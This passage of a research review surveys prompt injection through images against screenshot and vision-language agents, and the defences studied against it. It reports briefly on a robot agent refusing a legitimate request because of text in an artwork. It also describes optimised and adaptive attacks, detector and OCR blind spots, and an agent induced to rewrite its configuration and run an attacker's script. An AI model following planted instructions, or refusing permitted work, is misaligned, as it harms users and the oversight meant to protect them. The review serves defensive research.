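A third party on a trusted site often controls only one rectangle of the page, such as an advertisement or a product picture. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacker to a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1,280 by 720 screenshot. The attack left the site's own buttons, the page's code and the user's request unchanged.

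In this attack, an algorithm adjusts the picture until the model responds to the screenshot with the click the attacker wants. The attack doesn't rely on readable words, and the adjustments stay within limits meant to keep the picture looking like ordinary page content. The algorithm needs the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the picture would alter the output. The attacker can get these only from a model whose internals are available to download.

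Dai and colleagues tested 163 tasks on recorded webpages and looked only at the agent's next action. In one task, the user asked the agent to add a television series to a watchlist, and the attacker wanted it to click a button in an advertisement. Under the stricter of their two measures, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final choice matched both the attacker's action and button. By that measure, the attack succeeded in 70% to 97% of tasks across four small open models using SeeAct, a framework for web agents. It succeeded in 98.5% of tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running one of the same models. Plainly written instructions in the same rectangle succeeded in only 4% to 27% of tasks on SeeAct.

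This is good evidence that pictures have nothing like a reserved symbol. The rectangle contains 270,000 adjustable numbers, and an attacker can search them for a combination that changes the model's behaviour without writing a sentence that a filter could catch. This result doesn't show that images are uniquely vulnerable, because optimised attacks also succeeded more than half the time against the text models that StruQ trained to ignore instructions in marked data.

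The optimised pictures also worked less often on models they weren't made for. Dai and colleagues tried pictures made for an open model on two commercial ones, and the success rate fell to 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plainly written text succeeded about as often, at 13.5% and 12.3% for the better of two versions on each model. The pictures' success rate also dropped when the agent used a different screen resolution. Chang and colleagues optimised a whole image instead of a rectangle, and their attack succeeded 94% of the time on the open model it was made for and at most 1.3% of the time on GPT-4o.

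The attacker in MIRAGE is also less realistic than the small rectangle suggests, because the algorithm takes the user's request and the complete screenshot, and an advertiser doesn't normally know what a visitor has asked an agent to do. Each picture took about an hour to make.

Dai and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare pairs of screenshots and pick the malicious one. They picked the optimised picture in 22 of 300 comparisons. The other screenshot in each pair always contained a different attack, usually a much more obvious one. The test shows that the optimised pictures are less conspicuous than the other attacks, but not that people would miss them.

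### When the user's request competes with the image

The internals of commercial models are private, so an attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks on such models were often tested under easier conditions than real attacks face. In many tests, either the user had given no specific task to compete with the planted instruction, or getting the model to output a single word or short phrase counted as success.

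A harder test used 100 document images, each paired with a user question that the document could answer. The model also had a tool, with an instruction to use it only if the user's request required it. The attacker could change only the image and wanted one specific tool call, such as paying a bill or granting a guest access to a smart lock. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with exactly the right details, in the format that would run it. Saying it would make the call, or writing code for it, didn't count.

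In a second test, the model's trusted instructions included private details about a fictional user and a rule against revealing them. The attacker wanted one of those details.

| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, adaptive attack | Private detail, plain instruction | Private detail, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% | 99% |
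| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 0% | 99% |

The plain instructions, written in the style of those in VPI-Bench, mostly failed. This complicates the structural argument, because the models nearly always answered the user's question without following the instructions, even though they could read the text and nothing in the image marked it as coming from a stranger. Their training seems to have taught them to partly separate what a user types from what a picture contains.

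The test requires an exact tool call, so some of these failures might have come from the difficulty of getting every detail right. That can't be the whole explanation, because revealing a private detail requires no special format, and plain instructions never got the three commercial models to do so. They did work 53% of the time on one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B.

An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the model behaves, succeeded much more often. Chen and colleagues had another language model propose new versions of the planted text, tried them on the target, scored the responses and built on the best version, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. Their attack also does not compete directly with the user's request, because the model can answer the user and still do what the attacker wants.

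Repeated revision accounted for most of the gain on the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Before any revision for the particular case, the best set of planted texts succeeded 6% of the time on each. The median successful attack on Claude took 17 rounds, or more than 500 attempts, compared with one round on Gemini.

Like the StruQ models, these models seem to have learned a habit that covers the kinds of attack they are usually exposed to. A parameterised query, by contrast, still prevents SQL injection after an attacker has tried 1,600 different names.

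Attacks sometimes succeed even when the attacker can't test them on the target. Images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 produced the attacker's tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. When the attacker tuned the text on one document and question and then used it on another, the rates were 30% and 56%. Images optimised on open models, as in MIRAGE, succeeded in at most 10% of cases on each of the three commercial models.

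Chen and colleagues then simulated an OpenClaw agent that reads a public Discord channel. The attacker was a stranger in the channel who could post text and images. The agent had instructions not to follow orders in outside content, and the stranger's messages were wrapped in a further warning. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite a configuration file that it loads as part of its trusted instructions each time it starts, so one success could affect everything the agent did afterwards.

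Attacks that used only text never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even with up to 1,600 attempts per case, and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that combined text with an image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also sent one of these images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration, then downloaded and ran the attacker's script.

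These numbers don't measure how often screenshot agents fail. The images in the main test were single documents, with no windows, buttons or sequence of steps. They arrived in the user's message, which models learn to trust more than tool results. A screenshot agent usually gets its images as tool results, and Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work less well there, though they didn't test this. In the main test, the attacker knew the user's question and could retry hundreds of times on the same case. Simple defences lowered the rates unevenly, and newer models have since replaced all three commercial ones.

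### Heeding some signs and ignoring others

A model that ignored all text in images would have an attack success rate of 0% in all of these experiments, so Chang and colleagues also measured how often their image-editing and robot agents heeded legitimate text. This included copyright notices and notes about hazards, such as wet paint on a table. The planted text instead told the agent to do something harmful or unrelated to the task.

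The researchers compared each plan with the one the user's request called for and the one the text in the image called for. If the plan was closer to the second, they counted the text as followed. This measure is coarse because a plan that leans only slightly towards the text counts as much as one that follows it fully.

A filter that flagged and removed any embedded instructions or warnings reduced the success rate of planted text on GPT-4o to 0% across seven ways of writing it. The filter also reduced the share of legitimate text that the agent heeded to 0%, from 17% to 65% without the filter, depending on how the text was written.

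Drawing the model's attention to the text had roughly the opposite effect. In one version of their system, a separate call to the model first transcribed any text or symbols in the image. In another, a separate call judged whether the text was helpful or misleading, without that transcription. The full system did both and then told the planning agent which to follow, the text or the user. Each cell below gives the percentage of planted text followed, then the percentage of legitimate text heeded:

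| Model | No mitigation | Transcription only | Judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 1.8 / 97.0 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 2.9 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 98.0 |

Transcription alone made GPT-5, Gemini and Claude heed more legitimate text, but it also made them follow more planted text. On Gemini, the second increase was much larger than the first. With judgement alone, Gemini and Claude almost stopped following planted text, but they also almost stopped heeding legitimate text. GPT-4o, by contrast, heeded more legitimate text and followed less planted text with either step alone.

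With both steps in place, the trade-off nearly disappeared in these tests, but there are reasons to doubt that this would last. The judging model has no record of who wrote the text, so it must decide from the content and the scene whether the text is plausible. That worked in the experiments because the legitimate text read like a warning and the planted text mostly read like an unrelated order. A believable copyright notice written by a stranger would presumably pass. When the judge accepts a text, the system sets the user's request aside and follows the text alone, so a forged warning could stop the agent from doing its job.

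Chang and colleagues tested their system with the same kinds of planted text they had used on unprotected agents. They argue on theoretical grounds that an attacker who knew about the two steps would have a harder time, because the text must fool both. But 34% to 56% of optimised pictures still succeeded against the open model Qwen2.5-VL with the system in place.

In a small demonstration with a robot arm, GPT-4o made both errors. A user asked it to put a toy in a box, with a handwritten warning nearby that the paint was wet. GPT-4o ignored the warning and moved the toy. In another scene, it refused a legitimate request because words in a nearby artwork seemed to tell it to stop.

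### What the rates reveal about the cause

One successful attack proves that a system has no enforcement, but failed attacks prove much less. Chen and colleagues measured a 0% attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 with plain instructions and 47% on the same cases after more work on the attacks, and nobody knows how high the rate would be after 100,000 attempts.

The reason these attacks succeed is harder to establish. One possible reason is that pixels don't mark a boundary between instructions and data, but a model might also obey text it knows comes from a stranger, or lose track of where things are on the screen. The pop-up study has the most useful controls. When Zhang and colleagues left the pop-ups blank, the agents clicked them in at most 3.7% of steps, so the text in the pop-ups caused the clicks, not the visual clutter. The Set-of-Mark agents also received a text description of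 each pop-up through the accessibility tree. When that description was left empty, the click rate on OSWorld fell from 91.8% to 68.1%, so part of the attack's apparent visual effect came from the text description.

Zhang and colleagues also read the reasoning that agents wrote before they clicked. In some cases, the agent named the correct field and never mentioned the pop-up, but still clicked on the coordinates that the pop-up had supplied. Better labelling might not prevent this error, as with the misleading advertisement that Choudhary and colleagues describe.

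One of the pop-up tests comes close to measuring whether a label would help. It replaced a word on the pop-up with a notice that it was an advertisement. The screenshot agent's click rate fell from 93.3% to only 66.5%, even though the label was true, legible and part of the picture. An attacker can forge or omit a visible label, but the result still suggests that labeling without enforcement would leave many failures, at least for models of that generation.

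Comparisons between agents that read text and agents that read screenshots are hard to interpret. In VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 100% of the malicious jobs on Amazon when it ran in a browser and could read the page's code, but 31.7% when it worked from screenshots. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's defences, which protected only the screenshot agent. But the two agents also received different malicious jobs, and on Messenger the browser agent completed fewer of them, 16.7% against 46.2%. Nobody can separate the effects of the defences, the page's code and the choice of jobs from these figures.

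The comparison on the simulated chat agent has a similar problem. The jump from 0% to 90% on GPT-5.5 suggests that the image got past a defence that stopped text, but the text-only attack used a different technique from the one in the image, and the second attacker could use both text and an image. Chen and colleagues describe a warning wrapped around the stranger's text message. If the image had no similar warning, the attack may have succeeded because of that omission, which a developer can fix.

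Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may resist plain instructions in images because they have learned to treat such text as data. Chen and colleagues also suggest that models may get less training in following instructions in images, in which case they would tend to ignore legitimate instructions there as well as planted ones. Chang and colleagues' results for the older GPT-5 fit the second explanation. Without mitigation, it followed no planted text, but it also acted on only 3.7% of legitimate text. If that explanation is right, the resistance could weaken as developers train models to make better use of images.

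A cleaner experiment would keep the attacker, words, number of attempts and task the same, and change only whether the words arrived as text or as pixels. A second would keep the pixels and add reliable provenance labels. None of these five studies did either. Even those experiments would record only what the agent did, so they couldn't show whether an agent that followed the attacker's words had failed to recognize whose they were or had recognized it and obeyed anyway.

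## Whether models can learn the boundary: studies of internals and of training

Better marking could help an agent that loses track of whose words it is reading, but an agent that keeps track and obeys a stranger anyway needs different training or a program outside the model that limits its actions. Researchers can look for signs of which problem an agent has in open models, where they can read and change the vectors that the model computes between its input and its output. They can also train a model to respect the boundary and then test it on attacks it hasn't seen.

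### Telling a picture from a caption

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 11 open models keep track of what came from a picture and what came from text. They paired photographs with captions that described a different scene, such as a cat on a windowsill with a caption about people at a restaurant table, and asked each model either what was in the image or what was in the caption. They tested nearly all the models with the picture first and again with the caption first, so those models couldn't succeed by relying on the order.

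They scored each model's selectivity, counting only answers that clearly came from one of the two sources:

```
selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source
```

A score of 1 means the model always answered from the requested source, 0 means it had no preference, and −1 means it always answered from the wrong one. A model that picks the right source 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time scores 0.6. Another language model judged where each answer came from, and it agreed with human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

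Ten of the 11 models scored above zero, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to 1. Larger models generally did better, as did models whose developers put special marker tokens before and after each image.

The models can tell the two kinds of input apart without those markers. Hua and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors for image and text tokens as they enter the language part of the model, before it has processed them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. It identified the kind of token 99.9% of the time, compared with 49.1% when they shuffled the labels as a control.

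The team then altered the markers for the three best models. Removing the markers lowered selectivity, but not to zero. The team also swapped them, giving the picture the caption's label and the caption the picture's. A model that relied only on markers would have reversed its answers, but selectivity stayed above zero, so the models gave more weight to what the content looked like than to its label.

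Removing the markers mainly hurt answers to questions about the caption. The models still described the picture correctly without its markers, but their selectivity on caption questions fell to near zero. The markers hardly mattered when the researchers called the same words "text" instead of "caption", but mattered a great deal when they called them a "document". A prompt contains several pieces of text, and only the label identifies a sentence about a restaurant table as the caption.

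During processing, information about the source spread from the marker into the words that followed it. The researchers ran a model with the markers in place, saved the vectors it computed for the words and the picture, and copied them into a second run without markers. On caption questions, this raised selectivity for Gemma and Qwen from near zero to about 0.6.

Hua and colleagues also tried to make the models confuse their sources. They added one vector at the picture's positions and another at the caption's, and trained both until the model answered from the wrong source. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity fell close to −1 when they added the vectors at the markers in the early or middle layers, so the model described the caption when asked about the picture and vice versa. The intervention was crude and often garbled the model's grammar. In two of the three models, vectors added at the first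 or last position of the input also caused a lot of confusion.

An attacker who can only put text on the screen can't add vectors to the model's activations. Still, the model computes its information about where content came from, and a large enough change to its activations can override that information, a weakness that parameterised queries don't have.

### Two authors in one picture

These results are encouraging about a screenshot agent's ability to separate the user's typed request from everything on the screen, since the best open models can tell typed text from image content almost perfectly. But a model that can tell them apart may still give them the same authority. The study didn't test this, because it asked models only to report what each source contained, and no source contained instructions.

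The results provide much less evidence about boundaries inside the screenshot. In an inbox, the electricity bill, the stranger's message and the "Reply" button all reach the model as vision tokens, so a probe that separates vision tokens from text tokens would put all three in the same group. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether a model can tell two authors apart within one image.

Their caption experiment is the closest comparison. A caption sits among other text, much as a stranger's message sits among other parts of a picture, and the models had trouble picking it out without a marker. That suggests that text by two authors in one screenshot would also be hard to separate, since an outsider can copy any marker in a picture. The comparison isn't exact, because message bodies on a screen appear in a particular place and often in a particular typeface, and a model could learn to use those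 cues. But a stranger can imitate them, as in the notice that used the mail program's own colours.

Text inside a picture may also make it harder for a model to tell the two kinds of input apart. In one of the team's published examples, a photograph showed a building with a motto on its front, and the caption described a woman cooking. When asked what the caption said, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered with the motto. This is a single case, but screenshot agents mostly read written words inside images. The main tests used ordinary photographs, which differ from text about as much as an image can.

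### Building the role into each token

In text, several teams have tried to build the boundary into the model instead of relying on markers. Reserved tokens like those in StruQ mark only the edges of a document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal can fade in long documents because only a few tokens carry it, so they put the boundary information into every token.

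Besides the usual table of token vectors, Wu and colleagues gave the model a much smaller one with a vector for each of four roles: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The model adds the two vectors together:

```
input vector = vector for the token + vector for its role
```

The application supplies the role, and the model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning, which is further training on example tasks. Because the application adds the role vector to the text, someone who writes text the model reads cannot forge its role, as long as the application assigns roles correctly.

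Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with four kinds of hand-written injection, each of which tried to make the model print a particular word. When the training data contained no attacks, the injections succeeded on average 49% of the time with reserved tokens alone and 34% of the time with role vectors as well. The most effective kind, which included a fake answer to the user's request followed by a new instruction, succeeded 93% of the time with reserved tokens alone and 60% with both.

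When the training data did include attacks, both versions resisted those four almost completely. The researchers then changed the attacks to plant text at both the beginning and the end of the data, and the average success rate was 17% without role vectors and 10% with them. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks, and they tested only models of 8 and 13 billion parameters in single exchanges.

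Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, made a larger change to the vectors. When a token belongs to the data, the model rotates its vector by 90 degrees. It does this by splitting the vector into pairs of numbers and changing each pair in the same way:

```
(x, y) → (−y, x)
```

The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters for the model to learn. It gives the word "send" in an email a quite different starting vector from "send" in the user's request. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained versions with role vectors, and versions with only reserved tokens and a prompt that identified the data.

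The first experiment measured separation directly by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with reserved tokens, depending on the model, and had little effect on general usefulness.

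They also ran standard injection tests. The table averages their attack success rates over the six models, in per cent:

| Test | Reserved tokens and prompt | Role vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA benchmark, text attacks | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA benchmark, code attacks | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Attacks from the StruQ study | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| Variants of those attacks | 45 | 51 | 36 |

Results varied widely among the models behind these averages. On the StruQ attacks, rotation reduced the rate from 47% to 8% on Qwen3 8B, though the 47% varied a lot between training runs. On Llama 2 7B, the rate fell only from 44.3% to 43.7%.

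Zverev and colleagues found no gain from role vectors on Llama 2 13B, measuring 45.3% without them and 44.2% with them. Wu and colleagues, who introduced role vectors, had found a clear gain on the same model in similar tests. The two teams used different training data and different baselines, and either could explain why their results differ. The disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on a gain that one team reports for one training recipe.

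Linear probes suggest why rotation did better. In an ordinary model, a probe could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens only after several layers. With either role vectors or rotation, it could do so perfectly at the start. In later layers, its accuracy dropped to about the ordinary model's level with role vectors, but with rotation it stayed higher than for any of the other models.

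Zverev and colleagues confirmed that the rotation was responsible by taking a model trained with rotation and removing the rotation from the planted instruction only. The model then carried out the instruction almost twice as often. This is better evidence of cause than any of the attack experiments on screenshots provide, because the words, their position and the model all stayed the same. However, the method is far from enforcement, since the model still carried out the rotated instruction some of the time.

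### What an image version would need

In principle, the same rotation would work on vision tokens, since they are vectors too. An agent reading an inbox could rotate the vision tokens that cover a stranger's message and leave the rest unchanged.

The model would need a role for every token. Zverev and colleagues assume that the application knows these roles, as in an email program that always treats the contents of emails as data. For a screenshot, the application would need a provenance mask, which has gaps, and a rule for image squares that cover both a message and its surroundings.

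The stage at which the role is applied would also matter. Rotating the vision tokens after encoding would label the squares that cover the message, but not the traces of it that the encoder had already spread to neighbouring squares. Applying the role before the encoder would avoid this, but would require retraining the encoder.

A screenshot version would also need new training data. Both text methods used public collections of tasks in which the instruction and its input were already separate. A screenshot version needs pictures of screens with a role labeled for each region, paired with responses that use the information in a data region without following instructions that appear there. Some regions with different roles also have to look alike, or the model could learn to rely on appearance and ignore the label.

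A simpler version would rotate every vision token in the screenshot, which requires no map. It might not add much, because a model can have the information it needs to separate instructions from data without using it to choose what to follow. Vision tokens already differ from text tokens at this point, as the 99.9% probe accuracy shows, and models still follow instructions in pictures. Role vectors also made instructions and data perfectly separable at the start, but this barely reduced attacks in the tests by Zverev and colleagues.

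A vision-language model wouldn't treat every picture as data unless a developer trained it to, because an instruction in an image is sometimes the user's own. People photograph a handwritten question or a page of homework and expect the model to answer it.

### Training a ranking of sources

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a model is trained to follow when instructions conflict. System messages from the developer outrank the user's messages, which outrank tool results and other outside content. Wallace and colleagues proposed the idea for text models in 2024. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested whether it carries over to instructions in images.

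The team started from 7,192 text examples. Each had a system instruction, such as a requirement to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and a user request. The two were compatible in half the examples and conflicted in the other half. For the image version, the team turned each user request into a picture of plain black text and changed nothing else. A mixed set took half its examples from each version.

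The team trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and is rewarded for good ones. A simple program checked whether each answer followed the rule that should have taken priority, for instance by counting paragraphs. The training examples contained nothing about safety.

The tests, by contrast, were about harmful requests. In one, called FigStep, the harmful request was simply written in the image. A harder one swapped words in the image for harmless ones and supplied the key for restoring them as text, so the model had to combine the two. The hardest used mirror writing. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were as follows. All three trained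 versions also had the safety prompt:

| Test | Untrained | Safety prompt only | Text training | Image training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request written in the image | 28.0 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Request split between image and text | 29.0 | 27.0 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Mirror writing, where the model could read it | 11.2 | 21.6 | 29.2 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

Training on text alone only partly transferred. It more than halved the success of split requests compared with the safety prompt alone, but the model complied with mirror-written requests more often than before. Training that included images did better on all three tests.

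This advantage depends on the size of the model. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the safety prompt alone reduced the success rate of requests written in the image from 4.2% to zero, so training could not reduce it further. On split requests, text, image and mixed training gave success rates of 5.4%, 4.2% and 4.4%, which were not significantly different. These results give little reason to prefer image examples to text ones for the larger model.

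The fall from 28% to 0% is also weaker evidence of a learned ranking than it looks. Sansoterra and colleagues trained another version of the smaller model only on image examples in which the request and the system instruction were compatible, so no example required ranking one above the other. This version's rate on requests written in the image was also 0%, but its rate on split requests was 22.6%, compared with 5.4% after mixed training. The conflicting examples therefore seem to matter for the harder attacks, while training in reading and following image text, together with a safety prompt, is enough for the simplest one.

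The most relevant test for agents was SafeArena, in which a web agent receives harmful tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model completed 26% of them before training and 18% after mixed training. The safety prompt alone accounted for part of the drop, lowering the rate to 23.2%. The rate was 20.0% after text training and 21.6% after image training, so training on images was no better than training on text here. The agent completed 24% of safe tasks both before and after mixed training, so it didn't become less useful, though it was not very capable to begin with.

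Small differences in these results should be treated with caution. On split requests, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had a rate of 13.2% in the main results but between 29% and 31% in three further runs. In a sample of 100 answers, the judging model also missed 12 of the 43 that people considered unsafe, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Mixed training reliably lowered the rate on split requests, to between 4% and 5% in every run.

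The training modestly lowered the larger model's scores on two tests. Its score fell from 72.9% to 72.6% on MMMU, which tests image understanding, and from 82.6% to 79.1% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge in text.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which gives some evidence on whether models that comply have noticed the conflict. On split requests, the larger model with mixed training discussed how the system instructions related to the user's request in all 500 cases, according to an automated classifier, yet it complied fully with 4.4% of them. In one case, its reasoning included the rule against harmful content, which explicitly covered fiction, but it still treated the request as acceptable because it was part of a fictional game. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, but cases like this look much more like a failure to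 apply the ranking than a failure to recognise it.

### When image text counts as the user's own

A screenshot agent needs a different ranking from the one Sansoterra and colleagues taught. In their examples, the text in the image was the user's request, and the prompt told the model to treat any instructions in an image as part of the user's input. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users upload pictures. Most of the text in a screenshot comes from other people, though, and has to rank below the user's instructions.

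Giving text in images the user's rank could make a screenshot agent less safe. In half the training examples, the image text was compatible with the system instruction, and training rewarded the model for doing what the text asked. If a stranger's email asked the agent to forward last year's tax return, the request would conflict with no system instruction unless the developer had written a rule about tax returns. A model that applied this training faithfully would then treat the request as something the user wants. The researchers didn't test this, and the model might behave differently with a real screenshot.

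Their tests don't measure it either. In SafeArena and the three image tests, the user makes the harmful request, and success means that the model refuses. Refusing harmful requests doesn't protect against third-party injection, because a stranger's request can be harmless in itself. Users often ask for a document to be forwarded or a delivery address to be changed, and these actions do damage only when the wrong person asks for them.

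The method would be fairly easy to adapt. A training example could contain the user's request as text and a screenshot in which a stranger asks for something else, with a program that checks whether the agent did the user's task and not the stranger's. The screenshots would need clutter, since Sansoterra and colleagues name clean black text as a limitation of their training images. The training set would also need many cases where acting on the screen's text is right, such as an error message on a form or the landlord's emailed steps. Without such cases, a model could earn every reward by ignoring the screen, which is close to what GPT-5 did in the tests with helpful and misleading signs.

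Training of this kind could teach a model to give the user's requests priority over text in an image. It could teach the model to give one author's text priority over another's within the same image only as far as the model can tell whose text is whose. Commercial models already seem to have learned part of the boundary between typed requests and image text, but persistent attackers still got past it.

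### Steering the model toward the user's instruction

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ranks the user's typed instruction above anything planted in the picture, an order that suits a screenshot agent better. The method changes the model's internal vectors while the model answers, without changing its trained weights.

They began with pictures that had planted text attached to one side, so that the text hid nothing the user had asked about. For each picture, they gave the model the same input twice, followed once by the correct answer to the user's question and once by the answer the attacker wanted. They recorded the model's vectors at the last token each time and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. The probe was almost always right in most layers of Qwen2-VL-7B. Tests on video and audio gave similar results.

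Lu and colleagues conclude that models know which instruction they are following, but their probe alone doesn't establish that. It examined the model after one of the two answers was in place, so it may have detected differences between the answers rather than awareness of whose instruction they served. The team did test the probe on planted instructions from a different collection than the one it trained on, so its results can't come simply from memorising the training instructions.

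Their next experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed what the model did. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of vectors, from "answers the user" towards "answers the attacker". At each step of writing the answer, the researchers added a vector *v* along that direction or against it, with strength *α*:

```
new vector = old vector + α · v
```

Pushing against the attacker's direction made the model answer the user more often and carry out the planted instruction less often. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect. The effect was clearest in layers 8 to 18. With a large enough *α*, the model no longer carried out any planted instructions correctly.

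At that strength, however, the model also answered the user's questions less accurately than it did without an attack, even though the planted text covered none of the original picture. Raising *α* further made this worse. Lu and colleagues suspected that their direction was partly mixed up with one that damages the model's general ability. They found that at least two probes at right angles could separate the two behaviours with more than 95% accuracy, so they had more than one direction to choose from.

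The full system, ARGUS, looks for a steering direction that keeps the model following the user's instruction with as little loss of ability as possible, and adjusts the steering strength to each case. A detection stage turns the steering on only when it finds an injection, and a final stage checks whether the defence worked. In the reported tests, ARGUS stopped nearly all of the attacks while largely preserving the model's usefulness. Those attacks all told the model to print a random string, which is much simpler than what an attacker would want an agent to do.

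The steering acts on the model's behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't require a map of the screen, but it also can't treat one on-screen instruction differently from another. The training pictures contained ordinary questions about images, plus text that the model should always ignore, so when a tenant wants the agent to follow the steps in a landlord's email, steering might push it away from them. Steering also doesn't help when the detection stage misses an injection, because it switches on only after a detection.

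## Why detectors miss instructions in images

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a detector in front of it, a separate program or model that checks the agent's input for prompt injection. When the detector flags an input, the agent can stop or ask its user. The detection rate is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

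Detectors are fairly good at catching planted text phrased as a command. They miss instructions in images for four reasons, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Filters that receive only text

Most injection filters take text as input. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, point out that the filters in use don't examine the pixels of attached images. They attacked systems that search a private collection of pictures, such as medical scans, and return one. Their attacker types a harmless request and puts the real instruction, which tells the system to copy out what it found, in the attached image. They report that the attack worked almost as well with the instruction in the image as in the text. Their threat model assumes that text filters would let the image through, which is hard to dispute because a program can't classify pixels it never receives.

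In July 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep announced a similar finding. According to IT-Online, the company hid instructions in images in public code repositories, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed them when a developer asked them for work based on the repository. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep says the same models would have refused the attack as text. The company benefits from demand for this kind of protection, and IT-Online's report gives no success rates, so the announcement is weak evidence of how often this happens. It fits the experiment on the simulated chat agent, where GPT-5.5 resisted every text-only attack but usually followed attacks that combined text with an image.

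One possible fix is to give the detector the image itself. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that read text with detectors that take images. Its test data had 991 pieces of planted text and 2,022 malicious images from six published attacks on web agents, including the fake pop-ups and VPI-Bench, plus 2,707 harmless pieces of text and 948 harmless images. It tested six text detectors and six image detectors. In each group, one detector combined the other five and raised an alarm if any of them did.

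The strongest single detector in each group simply asked GPT-4o whether its input was malicious. The same model therefore did both jobs, and the comparison shows how much the kind of input matters. The detection rates for attacks that contained an explicit instruction, in per cent, were as follows:

| Attack | GPT-4o given the planted text | GPT-4o given the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pop-ups | 1 | 75 |
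| Posts on a forum and a code-hosting site | 61 | 93 |
| VPI-Bench, emails and messages | 55 | 94 for both kinds together |
| VPI-Bench, web pages | 96 | |
| Extra form fields | 92 | 78 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues think the other words in the pop-ups hid the instruction from the text detectors. A pop-up also changes the look of a page a great deal, which helps a detector that takes the whole image as input. The extra form fields, by contrast, were designed to blend in with the page, and detectors caught them more often from their text than from their appearance.

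### Two readers of the same picture

Running a large vision-language model on every screenshot is slow, so a developer might instead extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR) and pass it to a text detector. The detector then checks only the extracted text, while the agent acts on its own reading of the pixels. An attack gets through when the agent's model can read words that the OCR dropped or garbled.

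DeepKeep claims to have distorted text so that OCR scanners failed while the models could still read it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in PDF files, describes a related gap. A PDF holds both stored text and commands for drawing the page. A detector that inspects the stored text may miss an instruction that exists only in the drawn page, and a detector that relies on OCR may miss one that exists only in the file. *CrackedPDFs* tests only the stored layer, so it argues that this gap exists without measuring it. The same argument applies to agents that use both screenshots and the accessibility tree, because an attacker can put the instruction in whichever one the detector doesn't check.

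In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an OCR model on malicious screenshots and gave the extracted text to five text detectors. The best was the GPT-4o detector from the table above, which caught 38% of the planted posts and 39% of the form fields. It had caught 61% and 92% when Liu, Wang and colleagues gave it the planted text directly. The OCR model may have missed some of the instructions, and the detector may have overlooked others among the rest of the page's text. Extraction took 79 seconds per screenshot on average, so this particular OCR model is too slow for an agent that takes dozens of screenshots.

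Giving the agent the extracted text can also create a new risk, because the agent may follow instructions that it would have ignored in the image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about documents containing planted instructions to add a marker to the answer or put it in a particular format. The developer's prompt told the models to treat the documents as untrusted. On 89 documents, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B followed the planted instruction 1.1% of the time when it received page images, 41.8% when it received an OCR transcript of the same pages, and 71.0% when it received the original text.

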